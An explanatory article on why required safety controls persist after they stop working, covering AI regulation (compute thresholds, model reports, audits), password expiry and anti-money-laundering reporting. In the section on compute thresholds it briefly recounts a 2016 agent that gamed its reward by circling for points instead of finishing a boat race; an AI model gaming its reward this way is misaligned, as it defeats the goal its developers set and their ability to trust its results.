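# When AI safety controls are kept because regulators require them rather than because they work

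## What a required safety control is and how it can stop working

An AI safety control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a stated harm from an artificial intelligence system. Examples include checking the identities of an AI service's customers, testing a model before its release and publishing reports on its risks. Developers first adopted most of these measures voluntarily, but the European Union and several US states have since made some of them legal requirements. A mandated control is one that a law, a regulator or a binding standard requires, whether or not it works. The mandate stops a company from dropping a useful control to save money, but it also forces the company to keep a useless one.

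A company can comply fully with a rule that fails to achieve its purpose, as the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China show. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence to export advanced chips suited to AI to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to meet the terms of the rule and sold the modified versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, by the legal research institute LawAI, recounts that these chips were still of significant use for training advanced AI models, which the rule was meant to prevent. The rule changed which chips Nvidia could sell to China without a licence, but did much less to limit what buyers could do with them. The department banned the modified chips too in October 2023.

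Compliance here means doing and documenting what a rule requires. Efficacy is how much a control reduces the harm it targets. An inspector can usually establish compliance from a company's records. Efficacy is harder to establish because that requires estimating what would have happened without the control, which the records don't show.

### Controls that never worked, that decayed, or that nobody has measured

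The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was close to a control that never worked. Congress wanted to collect royalties on equipment for digital home copying and to stop people from making digital copies of copies. It expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes and wrote detailed rules for them, but they never caught on. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, such as a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply because the Rio took its music from a hard drive. According to LawAI, the Act was obsolete less than six years after it was enacted, although the exclusion was in the original text.

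US export limits on supercomputers worked for some years, then gradually stopped working. The government defined a supercomputer by the millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) it could perform, and in 1991 set the line at 195. As faster machines went on sale outside the United States, officials raised the line to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996, 12,300 in 1999 and, after three changes in 2000, 85,000. By then buyers could link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone could exceed any limit by buying enough machines that were each below it. The MTOPS limits still stayed in force until 2006. According to LawAI, the metric had no significant relation to the purpose of the controls for nearly seven years.

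Most of the AI controls that laws now require belong to neither group, because nobody has measured what they do. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws provision by provision. It lists duties to publish, to report incidents and, in Illinois, to undergo a compliance audit, but no duty to estimate how much harm these measures prevent.

General statistics on harm do not show whether a particular control works. After Anthropic launched its highly capable model Claude Fable 5, polls reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who experienced cyber incidents. Effective controls could explain that result, but so could good work by software defenders or criminals who had not yet changed their methods. An unmeasured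 control may work well, so it would be a mistake to assume it has failed.

### A formula for efficacy

A simple product shows where a control can lose its effect:

share of harm prevented = coverage × blocking rate × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of harmful attempts that pass through a point where the control operates. The blocking rate is the share of those attempts that the control blocks. Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to a route the control does not cover. In the formula, it is the share of blocked attempts that go on to succeed by such a route.

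Suppose a law requires AI providers to check their customers' identities to keep criminals from using the models. The numbers below are invented.

| | At adoption | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Blocking rate | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Displacement | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Share of harm prevented | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06 |
| Compliance | 100% | 100% |

Out of 1,000 criminal attempts in the first year, 900 go through a provider that the law covers. The check stops 720 of them, but 72 of those succeed elsewhere, so the control prevents 648. Three years later, only 500 attempts go through a covered provider. The check stops 150, but 90 of those succeed elsewhere, so the control prevents 60. Compliance stays at 100% because it measures only whether covered providers check every customer and keep the file, which they all still do.

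No single change in this example would have made the control useless. It would still prevent 36% of the harm if only coverage had fallen, 24% if only the blocking rate had fallen, and 29% if only displacement had risen. But the factors multiply, so a regulator who watches only one of them may see a tolerable decline while the share of harm prevented approaches zero.

The formula counts all attempts as equally harmful, but the most capable attackers may do most of the damage and are also the most likely to get round a check, so a careful estimate would weight each attempt by its expected harm. The formula also misses deterrence, because someone who never tries because of the check should count as a stopped attempt but will not appear in any provider's logs. Finally, it leaves out cost, and a cheap control that prevents 6% of a very large harm may be well worth keeping.

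### Four routes of decay

Controls block fewer attacks as adversaries adapt. Some identity checks rely on a person to judge whether a photograph is genuine. According to Epoch AI, US adults correctly identify AI-generated images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. Trained reviewers may do better, but a forger can still defeat more of these checks by switching to a newer image model, while the reviewers follow the same procedure as before.

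A control can also displace the activity it targets. If a provider closes a customer's account, the customer may download an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone run it on their own hardware. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the open-weight release of a dangerous model as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. Its earlier comparison put the average lag in general capability since January 2026 at four months. If those gaps hold, checking the customers of closed models delays access to a given capability by about half a year but does not prevent it. The delay is still useful, since AISI regards it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

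A control can stop working without any adversary when the system it covers becomes more capable. A developer may test a model on its own before release and find that it cannot carry out a long task such as a cyberattack. Customers then connect the same model to software tools and a lasting memory, and run it in a loop. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that this can turn a model of modest ability into a powerful agent, so much of the capability lies in the surrounding software. The developer's test was sound, but it covered a different system from the one in use, which lowers the blocking rate of any decision based on it.

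The last way a required control can stop working is through the wording of the law. Legislators can rarely regulate a risk directly, so they choose a proxy that is easier to define and measure and that correlates with the risk when the law is drafted. If that correlation later weakens, the law covers less of the risk, even if nobody tries to evade it. The standard example in finance is bank reporting of large cash payments, for which the United States still uses a threshold fixed in 1972, and the standard example in AI law is training compute.

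### Training compute as a drifting proxy

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn set out the main legal thresholds. California's law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, starts at 10^26 operations. New York's uses the same figure together with a training cost above $100 million. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk.

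The choice was reasonable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that compute is a better first filter than the other available metrics because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

LawAI defines governance misspecification as a legal rule that "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win a boat race in a video game, but rewarded it for points because they were easier to count than race positions. The agent learned to drive in tight circles collecting bonuses and never finished the course. A misspecified law can likewise fail to match its purpose. It may be underinclusive, missing conduct the purpose covers, or overinclusive, catching conduct the purpose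 does not cover. LawAI expects any compute threshold to become both soon after it takes effect.

Underinclusion comes mainly from better training methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even the low end is fast compared with how quickly legislatures usually amend statutes. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years; at a factor of 60, it will take about seven months to fall that far. A developer could then match the capability of the models the California legislature had in mind with a tenth of the compute that triggers the law.

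Several techniques further reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also use more compute when the model is answering, for instance by generating many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari suggests that this may reduce the training needed for a capability from 10^26 operations to 10^24, and finds that none of the EU threshold, the revoked US federal threshold and the emerging British code covers computation after training.

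Meanwhile, more and more models exceed the same threshold. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released by xAI in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, many of which will presumably be unremarkable by then. The states have limited this effect by applying their heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and KPMG estimates that only a few companies currently qualify.

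How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that the law needs a clear threshold but think this one measures the wrong thing, and they worry that some developers will stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, provided the law includes a way to update it. Legislators have partly met that condition. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. New York's law also covers models distilled from those above its threshold. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to assess whether the state's definition still reflects the technology.

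The supercomputer limits give some reason to doubt that updating a threshold will be enough. Officials raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, but the control still failed because, once machines could be clustered, the power of a single machine no longer indicated the risk. AI compute thresholds are also hard to update because regulators need to lower them to catch dangerous models that are trained more efficiently, but raise them to exclude the growing number of ordinary models above the line. No single figure can do both, which favours the European approach of letting a regulator add and remove particular models, although this gives the regulator more discretion and developers less certainty.

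### Which controls are law in December 2026

Three controls recur in the debate on AI regulation. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and what risk they pose. Model cards are published with a model and describe its uses, tests, limits and risks. The new laws require related reports and safety frameworks. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. An attestation is a formal statement by the developer or an outside party that such a test or another control was carried out.

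The main thing AI regulations have in common is a reliance on published documents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary texts by the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds that all nine include a published safety framework, though often in redacted form. The texts differ on outside testing. California and New York dropped a proposed testing requirement before passing their laws and kept only a duty to disclose the use of outside evaluators. Illinois requires an annual audit, and according to KPMG, the auditor will examine compliance with the framework requirements from 2028.

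In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties for the largest general-purpose models, and a code of practice offers developers one way to meet them. The Act itself does not require third-party evaluation, but the code commits its signatories to independent external evaluation of new models, unless a model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safer. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives August 2025 as the start of the signatories' commitments and August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the European Commission. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other means.

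US federal policy remains voluntary. A June 2026 executive order led to a framework that lets developers give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance system. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting in August agreed to the framework, but the government has not made the thresholds or the list of covered models public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excludes open models, which leaves the most obvious route of displacement uncovered.

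In a separate accord in September, six companies accepted independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The companies also aim to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review what the White House called "compliance with the Accord" (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

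A June 2026 draft bill in Congress would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also pre-empt state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. KYC is the least advanced of the three controls in law. None of the state provisions that KPMG compares requires it, and Ansari discusses it as a proposed US federal requirement for companies that rent out computing power.

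| | KYC | Model cards and similar reports | Red-team attestations and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Voluntary | Law, in force since January 2026 | Voluntary; use of outside evaluators must be disclosed |
| New York | Voluntary | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary; same disclosure duty |
| Illinois | Voluntary | Law, enacted in mid-2026 | Law; annual compliance audits from 2028 |
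| EU | Voluntary | Law for the largest models, with a code of practice as one way to comply | External evaluation under the code, with exceptions; not mandated by the Act itself |
| US federal | Proposed for computing providers | Voluntary | Voluntary review and audits; twice-yearly audits proposed |

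## Why organisations and regulators keep controls that no longer work

A company that knows a required control is useless will usually keep it, because dropping it risks a penalty that costs far more. Suppose an AI developer must run a test before each release, and the test no longer detects anything. In this invented example, the test costs $2 million a year, and if the developer stops running it, there is a 30% chance each year that the regulator will notice and impose a $50 million penalty. Dropping the test would save $2 million a year but add an expected annual penalty of $15 million (0.3 × $50 million). It would save money on average only if the annual chance of a penalty were below 4%.

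This calculation is the same whether or not the test works, as long as the harm would fall on other people. The mandate also makes it more expensive to adopt a better control. If the developer finds a new test that works and costs $3 million a year, replacing the old test would add $1 million a year. But while the law still requires the old test, the developer has to run both, which adds $3 million.

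The developer also has little reason to find out whether the old test works. If a study found that it didn't, the developer would still have to run the test, and a court could later use the study to show that the company knew its safeguard was worthless. The developer could use the result to ask the regulator to change the rule, but it would pay for the study alone while its competitors shared the savings.

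### Why officials rarely repeal a control

Officials risk more blame for removing a useless control than for keeping it. Suppose a serious incident has a 5% chance of happening each year, with or without the control. Over ten years, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the official has kept the control, critics will look first at the company or the attacker, and the official can point out that every safeguard was in force. If the official has removed it, critics will say the removal caused the incident. The official cannot easily prove them wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened with the control still in place.

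Repeal gives the official a 40% chance of taking the blame for something the repeal did not cause, while each company keeps the $2 million a year it saves. Good evidence published before the repeal would give the official a defence, but companies have little reason to produce it and regulators seldom have the data to do so.

### How a requirement spreads

An examiner with a checklist can spot a missing control in minutes, but can't spot a useless one that way. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in Australian construction. One contractor described dealing with four or five outside auditors in one year, each with a different view of what the company's safety system should contain. The easiest way to pass every audit is to include whatever any of the auditors might want.

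Compliance staff have built their skills and jobs around the control, and they may believe it works. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, then a researcher at Griffith University's Safety Science Innovation Lab, argued in remarks published by myosh, a safety-software company, that managers and safety staff are motivated to believe their current practices work. If results are poor, they conclude that workers are applying the practices badly. Someone who reasons this way will treat every failure as a reason for more training and never as evidence against the control. Vendors have a financial interest, since a company selling identity checks would profit from a law requiring them whether or not the checks stopped anyone.

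Other organisations then copy the requirement. A customer may write it into a contract, or a certification body may add it to its criteria. Each organisation revises its own copy on its own schedule, so repealing the original law does not release a company from the copies. In finance, where these pressures can be extreme, some banks report customers mainly to protect themselves, and some countries adopt rules to stay off an international blacklist.

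### Safety clutter

Researchers on workplace safety have studied the resulting build-up. In 2018 Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker named it safety clutter: procedures, documents, roles and activities that people perform in the name of safety but that do not make the work safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of North American construction, summarise the three mechanisms that the earlier paper identified:

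- Duplication means carrying out several similar activities that serve the same function.
- Generalisation means applying a rule outside the setting it suits, as when office staff have to follow the protocols written for high-risk field work.
- Over-specification means adding detail until a simple precaution becomes a bureaucratic task.

Rae and colleagues traced all three to two asymmetries. Adding safety work is easier than removing it, and incidents or outside pressure often prompt additions, while little prompts anyone to look for work to remove. Shire calls the result a "ratchet effect". In the organisations his group studied, managers demanded no evidence before adding a safety activity but strong evidence before removing one.

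The 2018 paper was mainly theoretical. It explained how clutter accumulates but did not estimate how much of any organisation's safety work is useless. Raheemy and colleagues wanted to make clutter easier to recognise on building sites. They held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 safety professionals, and one researcher then spent some 200 hours shadowing crews at 11 sites. From this, the team identified 11 types of clutter. Most were useful activities that were badly designed or delivered, such as a form with too many steps or a briefing for the wrong people. The rest, including practices that had outlived their original context, had little value however well people carried them out.

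Habit keeps many of the obsolete practices going. One safety coordinator, quoted in AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*, described a generic and outdated policy: "It is still there, but it does not match what we actually do now." A contractor told Lim and colleagues that the company had installed real-time vehicle trackers, yet drivers still had to fill in the journey form that the trackers had made redundant. The contractor said nobody had stopped to ask whether the form added anything. That account involves no penalty or examiner, so obsolete controls can stay in place even without a legal mandate.

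These studies mostly record what practitioners think of a control, which is weaker evidence than measuring whether it works, because a worker who finds a form pointless may be wrong. Raheemy and colleagues do not claim to have shown that clutter causes serious injuries. Lim and colleagues warn that the effects of removing supposed clutter have not been tested, so a company might remove a control that protects people.

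Organisations can run trials of their controls, though. In 2019, the Australian utility Logan Water and the contractor Downer began a trial of five of their administrative controls. According to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, the two organisations concluded that workers' "Stop Think Act Review" cards were ineffective and should be removed, while permits to work produced a lot of clutter but still had a use. A general campaign to cut paperwork might have removed both.

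### Decoupling

An older explanation for why useless controls survive comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them. Having the expected department or procedure makes a company look legitimate, which helps it attract money and support even if the procedure contributes nothing to the work. Since these procedures often get in the way, organisations keep them formally in place but do the real work separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also argued that such organisations tend to avoid close evaluation because it would expose the gap between procedure and practice. This is one more reason why so few controls have been measured for effectiveness.

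In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, a company adopts a policy but does not follow it, as when a developer promises to test its models and skips the tests. In means–ends decoupling, the company follows the policy, but doing so does not help achieve the policy's goal, as when a developer runs every promised test but the tests cannot detect the danger.

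An ordinary compliance audit finds only the skipped tests. Bromley and Powell thought that means–ends decoupling was becoming more common, partly because outside monitoring pushes organisations to follow their policies. Stricter audits can therefore lead a company that had ignored a useless rule to spend money obeying it. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check compliance with a developer's framework, so they carry this risk.

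Research on AI companies has the same gap. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI products. They found that companies increasingly use guidelines, toolkits and documentation. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments. The rest relied mostly on interviews, surveys and workshops, which can show what companies do but rarely whether it reduces harm. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to put "substantive accountability" ahead of procedural compliance.

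### Forced password changes

For decades, employers made staff choose a new password every few months, often every 90 days. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) gives two justifications for the rule. A leaked list of passwords would probably be out of date by the time an attacker got it, and an attacker guessing a password by brute force would run out of time before it changed. The US Department of Defense had a guideline on managing passwords by 1985, and expiry became standard practice without anyone measuring how much it hindered attackers.

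*The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) reports the first large test of password expiration. The researchers obtained the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina and asked how easily someone who knew an old password could work out its replacement. They suspected that most people make a small change to their existing password, so they listed 534 such changes. A computer tried these singly and in combination, and the most successful single change was replacing a 1 with a 2.

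An attacker who could test unlimited guesses on a stolen copy of the encrypted passwords could find the new password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. An attacker who had to type guesses into the login page could get into 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. The researchers could study only passwords they had already cracked, which may have made the accounts look weaker than they were. But their list of changes was incomplete, and they would have cracked more of the new passwords with a longer one.

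The forced change still stopped this attack on 59% of accounts in the first case and 83% in the second. The larger weakness is that few attackers wait for the password to expire. Gerlitz and colleagues cite a study by the security company Agari in which half of the stolen credentials were used within 12 hours. On a 90-day cycle, a password stolen at a random moment has an average of 45 days left, and an intruder who wants to stay longer can use that time to set up other ways in. Expiry probably did some good, but too little to justify the trouble it caused, which included employees writing their passwords down.

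The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reversed its advice seven years after the test. NIST's *Special Publication 800-63B* (2017) said that organisations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic password changes, which discourages the practice without forbidding it. In its answers to common questions, *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, NIST explains that expiry gives a false sense of security because attackers can apply the same small changes as users do. In the 2025 edition, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids the practice, stating that organisations "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", though they must force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. Private companies may follow the guideline voluntarily.

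In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on the draft of the new edition, Hickford (2024) told NIST that many security professionals still thought it recommended expiry, despite the reversal.

Germany has better data on what companies did after official advice changed. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) stopped recommending regular password changes in 2020, and Gerlitz and colleagues surveyed companies before and after, recruiting respondents through the BSI's own newsletter. In 2019, 72% of respondents said in answer to an open question that their company used password expiry. In 2023, 35% said so in answer to the same question, and 45% did when asked directly. The 45% figure is probably closer to the truth, since some respondents would not have thought to mention expiry unless asked about it. Newsletter readers are likely to be better informed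 than most, yet a quarter of them had not heard of the change eight months after it happened.

Thirty-six respondents in 2023 explained why their company kept expiry. Seventeen thought it improved security. Five cited official requirements, three cited customers and four cited their chief executive or internal policy. One company that was trying to drop expiry reported that "The auditor still has to be convinced." Outside demands therefore led some companies to keep expiry, but the most common reason was a belief that it improved security, which repealing a mandate would not have changed.

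Payment cards are one area where a binding rule on password changes remains. Companies that handle card data must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). An earlier version of the standard required a new password every 90 days. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, explains in its FAQ that the current rule applies only where a password is all a user needs to log in. Systems that also require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, are exempt. Where the rule does apply, companies can instead analyse the security of their accounts continuously and adjust access in real time.

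According to another of the council's answers, some systems that connect to the card-data environment without being part of it can still use password-only access. A company that only keeps the 90-day password cycle on these systems meets the card standard but not NIST's. It can meet both by adding a second factor or the continuous analysis.

The council was still inviting comments on this version from June to July, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). Old requirements can also remain in the software that companies buy to manage compliance. The vendor Cloudaware lists the superseded 90-day rule under the heading "Take Policies From" on its page *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor*.

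### When a control that looks useless is worth keeping

Some controls have benefits that don't appear in the usual records. Deterrence is the hardest to see because it leaves no trace in a provider's logs. An identity check that catches nobody may be deterring all would-be misusers or none of them. A regulator could find out by relaxing the check for a randomly chosen group of users and comparing the rate of harm in that group with the rate among those still checked.

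A control that fails to stop a crime may still help to solve it. The police might use a customer's identity file to find a suspect two years later, for example. A regulator could test this by taking a random sample of closed cases and asking the investigators which records they used and whether they could have got the same information elsewhere, such as from payment data. Suppose ten providers each spend $2 million a year on identity files, and the files prove decisive in four cases a year in total. That is $5 million per case, and legislators could debate whether the benefit justifies the cost. The sample would also show which details investigators use, so the regulator could stop requiring the others.

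A company can easily misjudge layered controls if it tests them one at a time. The table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 attempts at misuse. In the first, two monitoring systems catch the same 500 attempts. In the second, an identity check and a monitoring system depend on each other, because the monitor can spot a suspicious pattern only if the check has linked several accounts to one person.

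| Controls in force | Successful attempts, overlapping controls | Successful attempts, dependent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 600 |
| Only the first | 500 | 1,000 |
| Only the second | 500 | 1,000 |
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Removing either of the overlapping controls changes nothing, so testing each one separately would make both look useless. A company that acted on both results would remove both controls and double the harm. With the dependent controls, a company makes the mistake earlier, when it tries one before it has the other and sees no effect. Testing all four combinations avoids both errors. Ten controls would have 1,024 combinations, so in practice a tester has to pick out the few controls that plausibly interact. Password expiry is a real control whose value depends on another. The German office still tells companies to consider regular password changes if they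 cannot detect compromised accounts.

The last argument for keeping a weak control is political. People who want no controls at all will welcome evidence that one has failed, and they may block a replacement once it is gone. The German survey gives this worry some support. The office had told companies to detect compromised passwords instead of changing passwords on a schedule. Yet of the 66 respondents who answered a question about this in 2023, 25 said their company had no technical check, often for lack of time, money or staff. Replacing a control takes more resources than dropping it.

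Without limits, this argument would justify keeping every failed control forever, so it needs evidence as much as the others do. Researchers could count how often past repeals in the same field were followed by a replacement within two years, and check what happened to the harm those controls were meant to prevent. When companies propose a repeal, the regulator could offer them a different control that costs the same and has performed better in tests, which a company should accept if its only complaint is that the old control does not work.

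## What anti-money-laundering controls achieve when measured

Money laundering means disguising where criminal money came from so that its owner can use it openly. Banks in the United States have had to report large cash transactions since the 1970s, and more than 180 countries have since committed to anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. Researchers have tested whether particular duties in those rules work as intended, and the results are mostly poor. Nobody has shown how much crime the rules prevent overall, although several people have tried to estimate it.

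### What a bank has to do

Most of the American duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how they work. In outline, a bank takes four steps:

1. It checks who the customer is, usually from government documents, and judges how much risk the customer poses.
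2. It monitors the customer's transactions, often with software that alerts staff to large or unusual ones.
3. It files a currency transaction report whenever someone pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however innocent the reason. If the bank knows that several smaller payments were made by or for the same person, it has to add them together.
4. It files a suspicious activity report on any transaction of $5,000 or more that it suspects of involving a crime. A common trigger is structuring, which means splitting up cash to stay below the $10,000 line. Structuring is itself a crime.

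The bank must also appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and arrange independent audits. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) estimated that meeting all these requirements cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and about $21 million each in 2018. Compliance took up about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, checking customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost and reporting for 28%.

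The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which keeps them in a database. Investigators search it for a suspect's name or date of birth, so they usually see a report only if it matches a search. At the time of GAO's 2024 study, 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies could search the database directly. Nine federal agencies could also copy the data into their own systems, and other police forces could ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search on their behalf.

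### How often investigators use the reports

Banks, casinos and other firms filed about 167 million currency reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's main portal by the end of that period. The share was not much higher, at 7.6%, for reports filed in 2014, which had been available for nine years.

Agencies also search copies of the reports in their own systems, so GAO combined both sources for fiscal year 2023 and found that agencies accessed around 4 million of the 167 million reports, or less than 3%. This is lower than 5.4%, even though it includes more systems, because it covers one year of searches instead of ten.

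Counting how often reports are accessed can overstate or understate their usefulness. The system at IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the branch of the US tax agency that investigates financial crime, records an access whenever a page containing a report loads, even if nobody looks at the report. An investigator can also download 5,000 reports from the portal at once and read none of them. But the portal shows some of a report's contents in the search results, so an investigator can use the information without opening the report. And if one investigator downloads a report and shares it with colleagues, the portal records only one access.

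The count can be misleading for the longest reports. Agencies accessed 52% of the reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, against 2.3% of those that named five or fewer. GAO warns that this does not make long reports more useful, since a report with more names matches more searches. Some investigators told GAO that the long reports were hard to interpret and produced false matches.

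A low access rate, even if accurate, would not show that the reports lack value. Most entries in a telephone directory are never looked up, but removing them would make it much less useful. The cost of each useful report is a better measure. FinCEN's figures imply that filing a report costs about $3.40, while some banks and credit unions told GAO it cost between $10 and $81. If investigators access 5.4% of reports, each accessed report costs $63 on FinCEN's figures and as much as $1,500 on the highest of the others. Even $1,500 would be cheap for a report that solved a serious case, but very few agencies record whether that happens. GAO estimated that 13% of agencies track their use of currency reports, and of the 23 that described how they did so, two tracked anything related to outcomes.

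### What law enforcement says in their defence

Investigators value the reports. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 197 (60%) replied. From the replies, it estimated that 96% of agencies had used currency reports between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. In the earlier survey of staff at six federal agencies, GAO found that more than 72% had used some kind of Bank Secrecy Act report in their investigations from 2015 to 2018.

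The agencies could also describe how the reports helped. In one case, currency reports helped investigators catch a business owner who was defrauding a government benefits programme. Tax investigators use the reports to find shops that bank more cash than they declare. A report may also name the person who deposited cash for a business, which ordinary bank records may not.

This testimony deserves weight because it comes from people who do the work, but banks pay to collect the data and the agencies don't, so the agencies have little reason to give any of it up. Agencies that never use the reports may also have been less likely to return the survey.

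The same survey suggests that investigators could often manage without currency reports. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. But suspicious activity reports are also AML reports, so this is little evidence of the value of the system as a whole. Reports on structuring, which 60% of agencies regarded as an equally efficient substitute, also depend on the currency reporting requirement. If banks no longer had to file currency reports, criminals would have no reason to split their deposits, and the structuring reports would stop too.

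The tax agency has published the most detailed figures. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that IRS-CI searched the Bank Secrecy Act database in 94% of its cases in fiscal year 2025. Almost 89% of investigations had at least one filing on the main suspect. Nearly 80% of main suspects had a suspicious activity report and about 67% had a currency report. Nearly half of the investigations involved a main suspect with a currency report under $20,000. Over three years, cases that used the filings had a 98% conviction rate and brought in more than $450 million in forfeited assets.

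These percentages show that the filings are present in cases, but not that they made the cases possible. Many tax suspects run businesses that handle cash, which generate currency reports whether or not their owners are honest. GAO counted nearly 11 million business customers in the currency reports for 2023 alone. Interpreting the 67% requires knowing what share of similar people who were not under investigation also had a report. If that share were 50%, a report would be only weak evidence against someone. The conviction rate is also hard to interpret, because IRS-CI gave no rate for similar cases without filings, and prosecutors tend to bring cases they expect to win.

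The share of investigations that began with a filing is more informative. It was 11.7% in 2025, and some of those crimes might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Currency reports alone lead to far fewer cases. IRS-CI told GAO that they led to about 35 investigations a year between 2020 and 2022, when firms filed about 18 million of them a year. That is about one investigation per half a million reports, but it excludes other agencies, most of which don't count these investigations.

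Even when a case began with a filing, that does not prove the filing reduced crime. IRS-CI has a limited number of investigators, who would otherwise have worked on another case. The filing reduces crime only if its case did more good than the one it replaced, for instance by stopping a bigger fraud or deterring more people. None of the published figures measure this difference.

### Whether firms check their customers

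Shell companies are a common way to hide who owns money. A shell company can own property and hold a bank account without doing any real business of its own. Most have lawful uses, but if nobody has recorded the real owner, police who trace dirty money to the company can get no further. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets AML standards, says authorities must be able to find the owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that sell shell companies ask their customers for identity documents.

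Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether they do. The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails in their names to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company, gave tax, liability and confidentiality as reasons, and in nearly every version asked which identity documents the firm would need. The researchers varied the rest of the email at random so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

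In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo document. In 22%, they did not ask for any identification. One firm offered an anonymous company for an extra $25 to a customer who posed an obvious terrorist financing risk.

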